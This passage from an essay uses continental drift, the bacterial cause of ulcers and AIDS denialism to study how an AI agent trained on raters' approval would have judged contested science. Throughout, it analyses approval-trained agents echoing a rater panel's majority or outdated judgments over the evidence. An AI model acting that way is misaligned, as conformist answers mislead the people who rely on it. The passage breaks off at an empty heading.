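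Historians disagree about how widely the idea spread. According to Krill, most North American geologists never saw the paper, but Oreskes writes that Holmes was widely read and cited and that American opposition continued anyway. If Oreskes is right, a good mechanism was not enough to change American minds. Krill's account implies that one of the likely raters had kept the best argument for drift from the others, which would also have affected an agent that learned its geology from American journals.

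### The New York symposium

On the evening of 15 November 1926, the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium in New York on continental drift. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes it as the meeting that cemented the consensus against the theory. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* says that Wegener sat smoking while speakers insulted his ideas. But Krill says that Wegener never visited North America, and found no record of who attended the symposium or what they said.

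*American Intransigence* (2007) argues that American geologists had already discussed drift extensively, and that the meeting mattered little compared with the book published under its name in 1928. In this account, a few powerful geologists brought about the final rejection, ending with coordinated articles that Willis and Schuchert published in 1932. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents. The only evidence for these links was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted the idea.

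The 1928 book is a much better guide to what a contemporary panel thought than the evening itself. The convener, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift and invited Europeans to contribute so that his side would not look too weak. The abstracts show each contributor's position on drift.

### Who sits on the panel

*Theory of Continental Drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues) has fourteen contributors, including Wegener. Of the ten others who worked in North America, seven opposed drift, two favoured it in some form (van der Gracht and Frank Taylor, who had his own drift theory), and Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins found it probable but not wholly convincing. Of the three remaining contributors, all Europeans, John Joly and G. A. F. Molengraaff leaned towards drift, and J. W. Gregory did not object to it but thought vertical movements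 more important.

These opinions can stand in for ratings. Suppose an untrained agent is evenly split and each undecided rater counts as half a vote for each side. The table applies the formula for the trained optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$ as in the Vienna example.

| Panel | For drift | Against | How often the trained agent sides with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten North American contributors | 2.5 | 7.5 | once in 59,000 answers |
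| The same ten with du Toit, Holmes, Daly and the Swiss geologist Émile Argand | 6.5 | 7.5 | 19% |
| These fourteen with the three Europeans | 9 | 8 | 76% |

Adding seven raters changes the result from near-certain rejection of drift to a clear preference for it, although the evidence stays the same. The contributors were not a random sample, and the four people in the second row were included because they supported drift, so the table doesn't measure world opinion. But a developer in 1928 could have defended any of these panels as a group of distinguished geologists.

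Opinion on continental drift varied widely from place to place. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that Swiss and Dutch geologists accepted the theory quickly because it solved problems in the Alps and Indonesia, respectively. Germans were divided. The French, Italians and Belgians were mostly hostile, the Belgians because they thought the Earth's surface was too symmetrical to be the result of a break-up. Krill claims that most geologists in the southern hemisphere used drift as a working hypothesis after du Toit's book. So the permanence of continents never met the philosopher Peter Vickers's criterion for a settled fact, which requires at least 95% agreement among the relevant scientists.

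Specialty also mattered, but less predictably. The physicist James Trefil says that in Germany, theoretical geophysicists tended to support Wegener and hard-rock geologists tended to oppose him. But Jeffreys, a geophysicist, was his most effective critic in Britain, and du Toit, a field geologist, was one of his best allies. Many of Wegener's supporters had studied regions where drift explained something that had puzzled them. A developer could reasonably consider them either the best-informed raters or the most biased.

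### The evidence that changed minds

In the 1950s British geophysicists studied the magnetism of old rocks, which record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they formed. The rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Comparisons between continents, including India and Australia, increasingly pointed to drift rather than wandering poles as the explanation. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection. He proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, moves away on both sides and sinks at deep trenches.

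In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw how to test whether new seafloor forms at ocean ridges. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so if seafloor forms this way, the rock should lie in parallel stripes magnetised alternately in the normal and reversed directions. The stripes on one side of the ridge should mirror those on the other.

The stripes also give the speed, since it equals the distance from the ridge divided by the age. For example, suppose that the field last reversed 0.8 million years ago and that ships find the matching edge of a stripe 20 kilometres from the ridge:

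$$\frac{20\ \text{km}}{0.8\ \text{million years}} = 25\ \text{km per million years} = 2.5\ \text{cm per year}$$

The sea floor moves away from the ridge on both sides, so the continents beyond it separate at 5 centimetres a year. (The distance is illustrative.) If an earlier reversal happened 2.4 million years ago and the speed was constant, its stripe should begin 60 kilometres from the ridge. At the 11 metres a year that Wegener calculated for Greenland, the first edge would be 4,400 kilometres from the ridge, so the stripes can show that his speed was wrong as well as confirm that the continents move.

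By 1966 American and British scientists had confirmed the pattern. Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, followed in 1967 and 1968. In a survey of American geologists that Pellegrini cites, 22% had accepted drift before 1961, and about 87% accepted it by 1977. Jeffreys was still arguing against drift in 1970. The survey also found that geologists' acceptance of the theory had little to do with how well they knew the new literature. Some probably followed colleagues they trusted, so the later verdict is also partly a matter of approval.

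### One rating for a whole argument

Suppose an agent in the late 1920s gives drift a 40% chance of being right and, if continents do move, gives Wegener's forces a 2% chance of being what moves them. The agent should then give Wegener's whole account a 0.8% chance of being true. A rater with the same beliefs would be right to disapprove of an essay that defended the whole account.

But a single rating does not record which part of the essay the rater disliked. The reward model learns only that essays in favour of drift score badly, and it may give the next such essay a low score even if that essay leaves out the false forces. The agent then learns to avoid the true claim because it came with a false one.

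The 1928 book suggests that separate ratings would have come out differently. In his closing remarks, van der Gracht observed that most of the critics were not fundamentally opposed to some kind of drift, even on a considerable scale. He was a hopeful editor, but Schuchert's abstract supports him. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, calculated that Wegener's fit left gaps of up to 1,500 miles, but accepted that the continents appeared to have moved horizontally, by unknown amounts in unknown directions. If the question had been "Have continents moved sideways?", he might have approved of a cautious yes.

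An agent might also have tried presenting drift as one hypothesis among several, the approach Oreskes says Americans preferred. Some evidence suggests that this would not have been enough. Van der Gracht offered the theory as unfinished and asked only for a fair hearing, and most of the North Americans in the book still rejected it. Holmes was just as modest in his letter to Schuchert. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, relay a doubt that American geologists followed their own method. Rollin Chamberlin, whose father had named the method of multiple working hypotheses, listed 18 objections to Wegener and seemed mainly to be defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed.

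### Was suspended judgment right in 1926?

Trefil thinks scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were right to reject drift, because the data were not good enough. Fano and Macchia think the rejection was irrational. To assess the evidence, they start with a probability of only 5% for drift, because it was speculative, and then estimate how likely each piece of evidence was if drift had occurred and if it had not.

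| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Dividing the first number in each row by the second and multiplying the results gives 81. The starting odds were 1 to 19, so the final odds are 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%.

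The result depends heavily on a few of these numbers, which the authors chose knowing that drift was later accepted. Many palaeontologists of the time thought that land bridges explained the fossils well. Raising the probability of matching fossils without drift from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of drift to 46%. Du Toit's comparison had also not yet appeared in November 1926. Also setting the probability of matching rocks without drift to 0.3 lowers the probability of drift to 22%.

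A fair reader in 1926 could therefore have put the probability of drift almost anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and should have suspended judgment. Trefil's argument supports this too, since weak data for drift are a reason not to accept it but do not show that continents don't move. The North American panel might have rewarded an agent for saying that continents had perhaps moved somewhat but that Wegener had not proved his case. The difficulty would have come later, when an honest agent should have raised its estimate after du Toit's book and Holmes's paper, just as Willis and Schuchert were persuading American geologists that the matter was closed.

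No lives depended on whether continents drift, so advice about the theory concerned what to teach and what to investigate. An agent that wrote textbooks for American professors would probably have left the theory out. The 1932 edition of Longwell's textbook has an index entry for the "Continental-drift hypothesis", but the term does not appear on the page listed. Krill infers that someone removed it after the index was compiled.

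### Would the agent have proposed measuring the ocean floor?

An agent could not have proposed looking for the magnetic stripes in 1926, because geophysicists had not yet established that the Earth's magnetic field reverses repeatedly, let alone dated the reversals. But it could have proposed other work on the sea floor. Molengraaff had argued in 1916 that the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic was the scar left where the continents broke apart, and so must consist of dense volcanic rock. By 1928 he could cite measurements that the Dutch scientist Felix Vening Meinesz had made from a submarine, which showed stronger gravity than expected over the ridge, as Molengraaff's idea implied. An agent that knew of this work could have recommended more surveys and samples of the ridge.

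American overseers sometimes approved research into ideas they doubted. The Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for du Toit's journey, with help from Daly. In the 1928 book, Wegener suggested a test that didn't require a ship. Some geologists had reported ice-age deposits around Boston and in Oklahoma, Kansas and Colorado, from a time when his theory placed those regions in or near the tropics. He wrote that the deposits flatly contradicted his theory if they were really glacial. A sceptical American panel would probably have liked this proposal, because it would have expected the result to go against Wegener. According to Krill, later work showed that none of the deposits came from an ice age of that period.

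The agent could also have warned against relying on the Greenland measurements. At Holmes's rate of 5 centimetres a year, a continent moves about 3 metres in 62 years, but the older longitudes were uncertain by more than 80 metres. The expeditions could refute Wegener's rate, but they could not have detected drift at a realistic rate. A panel of critics would have had no reason to object to that calculation, although it removed a convenient argument against drift.

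A large survey of the ocean floor would have been harder to get approved, because it was expensive and most of the panel thought the theory behind it was unlikely. After the Second World War, the US Office of Naval Research supported such surveys for military purposes. Geologists therefore did not have to agree that drift was worth testing before they could get the data that settled the question.

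## The bacterial cause of peptic ulcers

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Up to one person in ten gets one. In the early 1980s most gastroenterologists (specialists in the digestive system) blamed stomach acid and prescribed drugs that reduce it. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that most ulcers are caused by infection with a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They were right, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

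Scientists probably did not drop the bacterial hypothesis because of one bad study in 1954, as the popular story claims. That story also exaggerates how closed-minded experts were and how much they mocked the two men who later revived the hypothesis. The historical test gives different results for 1954, 1984 and 1994 because the evidence changed so much over that period.

### The study that found no bacteria

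In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. But he had stained the samples with haematoxylin and eosin, which shows spiral bacteria poorly. Silver stains show them much better, as Freedberg and Barron had pointed out in 1940 in a paper that Palmer cited.

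A large sample can't make up for a stain that misses the bacteria. Suppose a reader in 1954 thought there was a 30% chance that bacteria live in the human stomach. If a reliable stain had only a 1% chance of missing them in the whole sample, Palmer's failure to find any should have lowered the reader's estimate to 0.4%. If his stain had an 80% chance of missing them, the estimate should have fallen only to 26%. These percentages are invented, but all 1,180 samples went through the same stain, so they could all be wrong for the same reason, like a panel of experts who share an error.

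Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, trace the story of Palmer's influence mainly to Warren and Marshall. One history that Marshall co-wrote describes the bacteriology of the stomach after Palmer as "frozen in ice". To find out whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to stop, Radomski and colleagues searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed them among many other possible causes.

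The search covered only work in English, and software rather than people had labeled 80 of the resulting papers by subject. It is still much better evidence than the recollections behind the popular story. By 1954 hardly anyone writing in English was working on a bacterial cause, so Palmer's study can't have been the main reason researchers abandoned the idea.

Some of the earlier bacterial research had lost credibility. Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended cutting out the sources of infection, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced vagotomy, a fairly effective operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Other physicians blamed stress or an "ulcer personality", especially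 after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Many thought that several causes acted together.

### The agent in 1954

In 1954, an honest agent and an approval-trained agent would have given much the same verdict on whether bacteria cause peptic ulcers. The bacteria that researchers had blamed so far were the wrong ones, and reducing acid helped patients, so a fair reader of the evidence might have given a bacterial cause a 5% or 10% chance. Both agents would also have given the same advice, because nobody knew which bacterium to treat or which drugs would kill it.

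The two agents might well have proposed different experiments. An agent that had read Freedberg and Barron could have suggested staining a few dozen of Palmer's samples again, this time with silver. This would have cost very little, and even a 5% chance of finding the cause of such a common disease would have justified it. A panel at the time would probably have had little reason to object.

But an acceptable proposal still loses if the raters prefer another one. Radomski and colleagues found 234 papers from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned peptic ulcers and vagotomy, and 10 that mentioned peptic ulcers and bacteria, most of them for unrelated reasons. If four raters in five preferred another study of vagotomy to the silver stain, the trained agent would almost never propose the stain.

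### How a better treatment can go untested

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to introduce a model of how scientists who each behave sensibly can settle on the worse of two options. The model came from economics, where it describes gamblers choosing between two slot machines. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with the example of clinicians choosing between two drugs.

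Each clinician starts with a belief about how often each treatment works. In every round, each clinician gives a batch of patients the treatment they think works better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and choose again. Nobody tries the treatment they think is worse just to learn more about it.

In one version of the model, a belief works like a small number of imaginary past patients. If a clinician starts with $a$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures, and then sees $s$ successes among $n$ real patients, the estimated success rate is

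$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

In an invented example, antibiotics heal 60% of ulcers and acid suppression heals 50%. Ten clinicians all start as if they had seen acid suppression heal two of four patients (50%) and antibiotics heal one of three (33%). In the first round, each clinician chooses acid suppression for ten patients. If 50 of the 100 patients heal, the estimate for acid suppression becomes 52/104, still 50%. The estimate for antibiotics stays at 33% because nobody has tried them.

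The same thing happens in the next round and probably in every later one, so the clinicians never try the better treatment. They would have switched after the first round only if 32 or fewer of the 100 patients had healed, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries.

Contact between clinicians makes no difference here, but it does if some of them initially favour antibiotics. Suppose Anna and Ben start with two successes in three for antibiotics, and each treats ten patients with them. Anna is unlucky and only three of her patients heal, while six of Ben's do. The table shows their estimates for antibiotics, which they compare with 50% for acid suppression.

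| | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't share results | 5/13 (38%) | 8/13 (62%) | Anna stops, Ben continues |
| They share results | 11/23 (48%) | 11/23 (48%) | Both stop |

If they share their results, Anna's bad luck ends research on the better treatment. If they don't, Ben carries on, and his later results can reach the others. Zollman found the same pattern in simulations. Groups in which everyone shared everything agreed faster, but they settled on the worse option more often than groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours.

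### Adding approval-trained agents

Purely as an illustration, suppose we include AI agents in this example, and each one learns which treatment most clinicians favour and recommends it. The agents treat no patients, so they add opinions to the discussion but no data.

If clinicians learned only from patients' results, as in Zollman's model, these agents would change nothing. In practice, a clinician may well take a recommendation as a sign that somebody has evidence. Suppose Ben has not heard about Anna's patients and counts each recommendation of acid suppression as one more patient whom antibiotics failed to heal. Four recommendations lower his estimate from 8/13 to 8/17, or 47%, and he stops testing antibiotics. Now nobody is testing them, and the agents recommend acid suppression because every clinician prefers it. Ben's own results were good, but the recommendations that outweighed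 them contained no information about any patient.

Agents could also do harm by planning experiments. If they planned half of all trials and always chose the majority's treatment, half of the opportunities to test the other one would disappear. But an agent that proposed trials of the neglected treatment would produce the data that the clinicians lack. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, review several ways to keep rival options in use long enough to test them. Stubborn scientists help, but they also delay agreement once the evidence is good. Wu and O'Connor prefer methods such as having funding bodies spread research across topics. They also report that conformity usually makes groups in these models learn less well, which is a concern for agents trained to conform.

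### Objections to the model

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that his result about sharing was fragile. Less contact between researchers helped only if there were few of them, each round produced little data, and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it only slowed them down. In one version, Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 49.9%. Frey and Šešelja's *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* cites real success rates of about 90% for antibiotics and under 30% for antacids. With a gap that large, a few dozen patients would usually have been enough to show which treatment was better.

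Frey and Šešelja also made the simulated scientists more cautious. In some runs the scientists changed theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds, and in others they treated two theories as equally good if their estimated success rates were close. Either change removed the advantage of less contact between scientists.

They then looked for simulations that resembled the history of ulcer research, in which both theories remained in contention for most of the period and a mistaken consensus lasted less than a third of it. About 7% of the runs with little contact matched, but only 0.6% of those with full contact did. They concluded that too much sharing was unlikely to have caused the mistake. However, they assumed in their timeline that scientists had pursued the bacterial hypothesis until the 1950s, which Šešelja's later work with Radomski and Naumann contradicts.

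That later work also makes the case a weaker example of a misleading result spreading too widely, because Palmer's result came too late to cause the damage. Radomski and colleagues add that wide circulation should have made somebody more likely to notice that the stain was unsuitable.

These objections weaken the story of Anna and Ben much more than the simpler example in which everyone starts out doubtful. The simpler example requires only that researchers work on what looks most promising, and it matches the near-absence of bacteria from the ulcer papers of 1943 to 1953. But it leaves out the possibility that somebody may escape the trap by coming across the evidence while doing something else.

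### Warren's bacteria

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria on a stomach sample from a man who had indigestion but no ulcer. According to the philosopher Paul Thagard in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), Warren was not investigating ulcers at the time. He asked for a silver stain, which he had used before to look for the bacteria that cause syphilis, and saw large numbers of the spiral bacteria. Over the next two years he found them in many other samples, usually where the stomach lining was inflamed (gastritis).

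Warren could not interest gastroenterologists in the bacteria until 1981, when the head of the hospital's gastroenterology department suggested that a trainee, Barry Marshall, work with him. In 1982 they studied 100 patients who were already due for an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube and can take a tissue sample. Separate departments recorded the patients' diseases and whether they had the bacteria, so neither record could influence the other.

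All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 77% of those with stomach ulcers and 50% of those whose stomachs looked normal. If duodenal ulcer patients had carried the bacteria at that 50% rate, the chance of finding them in all 13 would have been one in 8,192. The association was almost certainly real, but the study could not show what caused it. The bacteria might have thrived in people who already had ulcers. Marshall and Warren had some evidence against this, because the bacteria were not especially common at the edges of stomach ulcers.

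In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterological Society suggesting that the bacteria might cause ulcers. The society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting, but not Marshall's. That September he presented the work to microbiologists in Brussels, who were much more interested.

Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, attributes the difference to training, because gastroenterologists already had a theory of ulcers and microbiologists did not. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist, heard Marshall speak that year and thought Marshall was a madman. Blaser later became a leading researcher on the bacterium.

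*The Lancet* published the study of 100 patients in 1984 despite negative referee reports. The paper was more careful than its reputation suggests. Marshall and Warren wrote that such a study could not prove cause and effect, but they believed the bacteria were related to gastritis and "probably" to ulcers.

In the same year Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria, after an endoscopy had shown that his stomach was healthy. About a week later he was vomiting and had foul breath, and a tissue sample showed gastritis and the bacteria. For gastritis, this largely met Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease, which require researchers to produce the disease by introducing the microbe. Marshall recovered without developing an ulcer, so the experiment, though the most famous in the story, did not show that the bacteria cause ulcers.

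### The agent in 1984

An honest agent would have been unsure in 1984. There was good evidence for the acid theory. Kimball Atwood, a physician writing for Science-Based Medicine, notes that reducing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment, which suggested that acid was not the whole explanation. Thagard calls the mid-1980s evidence for a bacterial cause "meager", and says that even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed when speakers pushed it too hard.

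The best verdict was therefore something like "possible, but unproven". A panel of gastroenterologists might have accepted that, but would probably have preferred a confident answer in favour of acid. As with continental drift, the choice of raters could have decided the result. On the same assumptions as before, if six gastroenterologists preferred the acid answer and four microbiologists the bacterial one, the trained agent would give the bacterial answer about 2% of the time. With six microbiologists and four gastroenterologists, it would give the bacterial answer 98% of the time.

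A scoring guide written by physicians in 1983 would probably have penalised recommending antibiotics to every ulcer patient. That recommendation would have been premature, because nobody had yet shown which drugs worked. Marshall's team later found that the bacteria quickly became resistant to the antibiotic tinidazole when patients took it without a bismuth compound, which also kills the bacteria. Sensible advice would have been to keep reducing acid and to enrol patients with recurring ulcers in a trial.

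That trial, which tested whether ulcers returned after the bacteria were killed, was also the obvious experiment to propose. The panel's disbelief might have helped an agent win approval for it. The cancer researcher David Forman considered Marshall's claims "totally crazy" but worth disproving, and he eventually concluded that the bacterium was a major factor in ulcers and stomach cancer. An agent could have earned Forman's approval by designing the study that he expected to prove Marshall wrong.

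### The trials that settled it

Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to bismuth or the acid-reducing drug cimetidine, and to tinidazole or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still did. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21% of the patients without the bacteria and in 84% of those who still had them.

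These figures compare patients by whether the bacteria disappeared, not by their randomly assigned treatment, so patients who cleared the infection might have differed from the others in some other way. Critics also objected that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining, regardless of its effect on the bacteria. Bismuth darkens stools too, so patients could guess which treatment they had received.

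In 1993, Austrian researchers answered the objection about bismuth by testing a treatment without it. They gave some patients the acid-reducing drug ranitidine alone and others ranitidine with two antibiotics. Ulcers returned in 85% of the first group and 2% of the second. A team in Houston had already found that ulcers returned in 95% of patients who had healed on ranitidine alone, all of whom were still infected.

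The acid theory was partly right. Acid-reducing drugs still helped, and in a Dutch trial, adding one to bismuth and antibiotics raised the cure rate from 83% to 98%. The infection seems to increase acid secretion. Aspirin and similar painkillers, not bacteria, cause about a third of stomach ulcers.

### How much resistance was there?

The decisive evidence arrived between 1988 and 1993, and an official US panel endorsed antibiotics in February 1994, which is quick for a change in the treatment of a common disease. Atwood argues that a lack of techniques delayed the discovery more than dogmatism did. Safe ways to take stomach samples from living patients became widely available only in the late 1970s. The bacterium also grows slowly and needs unusually little oxygen. Marshall and Warren's laboratory failed to grow it 34 times because staff threw the dishes away after two days. The thirty-fifth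 attempt succeeded because the dish stayed in the incubator over Easter.

On this account, gastroenterologists changed their minds about as fast as the evidence allowed. That seems right for the years after 1984, at least for researchers, but it is less convincing for the decades before, when silver stains were available and almost nobody used them to look for the cause of ulcers.

The strongest example of resistance is the case of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece who began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958. He eventually claimed to have treated about 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would receive his treatment and 50 the usual one. The authorities refused, and the following year a medical disciplinary committee fined him. He died in 1980, before Marshall began his research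 on ulcers.

Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out that Lykoudis never identified a bacterium and relied on his patients' testimony, as promoters of useless cures also do. Such weak evidence was a good reason not to approve the drug in 1967, but a much weaker reason to refuse the trial, which could have shown whether he was a quack. An agent that learned from those officials would have been right to warn patients about an untested medicine, but it would also have learned not to propose testing it.

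Thagard found that the makers of acid-reducing drugs did not fight the bacterial theory, although those drugs were among the most profitable ever sold. But no company stood to gain much from trials of cheap, unpatented antibiotics, so researchers often had to pay for early studies with money meant for other projects.

### The agent in 1994

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel that met in February 1994 had fourteen members, chosen for their expertise and because they had not publicly taken a side. After hearing from 22 researchers, including several sceptics, the panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. An agent trained on the panel's approval would have given the right verdict and the right advice. It could also have earned approval for investigating remaining questions, such as why most infected people never get an ulcer.

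An agent trained by ordinary physicians might have done worse. In 1996 many still prescribed only acid-reducing drugs, and some patients had to tell their doctors about the new antibiotic treatment. A few researchers also remained unconvinced. In 1995 John Graham argued in *The Lancet* that nobody had met Koch's postulates for ulcers, so medical bodies were wrong to recommend antibiotics. He was correct about the postulates, but trials had already shown that removing the bacteria stopped most ulcers from coming back.

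The date of the ratings would have mattered as much as the choice of raters, because a reward model keeps predicting the judgments it was trained on even after the raters change their minds. If developers had collected their ratings in 1984 and never updated them, the agent would still have been steering patients away from antibiotics after the NIH panel recommended the drugs.

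## Dissent that was wrong, and how often consensus is overturned

Siding with dissenters on AIDS would have been a disastrous mistake, though the histories of hand washing, continental drift and stomach ulcers could easily persuade a reader, or an AI system, to favor dissenters. In 1987 the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg disputed the view, held by nearly all AIDS researchers, that HIV causes the disease. He was wrong, but South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took the idea seriously, and his government held back drugs that could have prolonged hundreds of thousands of lives.

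### Peter Duesberg's argument

Duesberg's credentials made him seem more likely to be right than Warren and Marshall, who were correct about ulcers. He was a professor at Berkeley and, from 1986, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1970 he and Peter Vogt had discovered the first known cancer gene in a virus. But he never did experiments on AIDS, as Hehlmann (2026) notes in the sympathetic obituary *Prof. Peter Duesberg*.

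Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, traces organised denial that HIV causes AIDS to Duesberg's 1987 article. Duesberg concluded that HIV was not enough to cause AIDS and that there was no good evidence it was even necessary. At the time nobody could clearly explain how HIV caused AIDS, so it was reasonable to ask for better evidence. Duesberg and other dissenters variously blamed drug use, malnutrition, environmental toxins and AZT, the first drug against HIV.

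People with haemophilia provided a good test of whether HIV causes AIDS, because many of them had caught HIV from the blood products used to treat their condition, while others had not. According to AIDSTruth's *Science Magazine Special News Report*, Duesberg himself accepted that this group offered the best test.

In Britain, the annual death rate among men with severe haemophilia stayed at 8 per 1,000 for those without HIV, but reached 81 per 1,000 in 1991–92 for those with it. Between 1985 and 1992, 403 HIV-infected patients with haemophilia of any severity died. About 60 would have died if their death rates had matched those of uninfected patients.

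Haemophilia could not explain this difference. At a meeting of Mbeki's advisers in 2000, a Dr Koehnlein blamed AZT for the same rise in deaths. These figures alone can't refute that, because uninfected patients had no reason to take the drug. But doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, six years before the first trial of AZT as a treatment for it appeared. Karetnikov (2015), in *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, adds that several laboratory workers accidentally infected themselves with purified HIV and developed AIDS-like symptoms.

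### South Africa's treatment policy

In 1999 Mbeki was under pressure to provide AZT to pregnant women with HIV, because the drug makes them less likely to pass the virus to their babies. He announced that AZT was toxic and that the government would not supply it, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government also restricted the use of nevirapine, another drug that protects babies, although the country could get it free. In 2002 it obstructed a $72 million grant for fighting AIDS in KwaZulu-Natal province.

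In May 2000 Mbeki brought together 32 advisers, including Duesberg, other dissenters and leading HIV researchers. They split into two factions, so the report of the Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001) contains two sets of recommendations. One faction wanted treatment guidelines, and AZT for pregnant women where resources allowed. The other said doctors should never give AIDS patients antiretrovirals, the drugs that act against HIV. This faction recommended better food and sanitation, as well as massage, music therapy and yoga to "detoxify" the body.

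In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) calculated the harm the policy caused. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients who could have received treatment and the share who did.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated (at most, until 2004) | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
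|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 people. The researchers assumed that treatment would have extended these people's lives by 6.7 years on average, or about 2.2 million years altogether. They used a similar method to estimate that 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine, and that these infections led to the loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

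The weakest input is the share of patients who could have been treated, since nobody can observe a policy that the government didn't adopt. Assuming 40% coverage by 2005 lowers the estimate to 226,800 lives, and assuming 70% raises it to 503,300. The researchers considered their assumption of 50% cautious because Botswana had reached 85% and Namibia 71%, though both countries have far fewer people to treat.

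The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared the rest of South Africa with the Western Cape, which defied national policy and provided the drugs. If the whole country had provided them at the same rate, about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*. The Western Cape is one of the richer provinces, so the others might not have matched its rate. But it's reassuring that two different comparisons give such similar totals, even though they cover different periods.

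Duesberg was not responsible for all of these deaths. Mbeki had already turned against AZT before he convened the panel, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* suggests that his supposed anti-colonial agenda may have been an important factor.

### What the agent would have got right

An agent trained on the approval of AIDS researchers would have said that HIV causes AIDS. Suppose 95% of them preferred that answer to a denial, and the untrained model gave each answer half the time. By the formula for the trained optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$, the agent would then deny that HIV causes AIDS about once in six trillion answers. Training would have removed Duesberg's denial from the agent's answers in the same way that it removed Semmelweis's doctrine.

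Its advice would have been right too, and the case for nevirapine didn't depend on being sure that HIV causes AIDS. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that 60,000 babies a year caught the virus from their mothers and that a single dose for mother and baby cut transmission by 47%. Reaching 55% of the mothers would have prevented about 15,500 infections a year. Someone who gave Duesberg an even chance of being right should still have expected the drug to spare about 7,750 babies a year from a fatal disease. In South Africa the experts recommended the inexpensive precaution, as the dissenter had in Vienna.

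The agent would not have had to hide the drugs' drawbacks, because nobody on Mbeki's panel denied that the drugs were toxic. Some of the dissenters' other objections were fair. For example, they cited a trial in which AZT did not prevent AIDS in infected people who had no symptoms. That was a good reason not to give AZT alone to people without symptoms, but it was weak grounds for withholding drug combinations from the sick.

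The panel recommended rechecking South Africa's HIV tests against stricter methods. An agent could have proposed this to AIDS researchers without much risk, since they expected the tests to pass. The South African scientist Malegapuru Makgoba had already reported false-positive rates of 0.23% to 1.6% at three institutions. But the dissenters also wanted to suspend all HIV testing until someone had proved its relevance, and two of them specifically included testing by blood banks. That would have put patients at risk to settle a question that researchers could have studied with stored blood.

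All of this assumes that the right overseer supplied the ratings. If Mbeki's government had supplied them, the agent would have learned to advise against the drugs. If the raters had been divided evenly between the two factions, a model that started evenly split would have stayed that way, and half of its answers would have been dangerous.

### Vickers's 95% criterion

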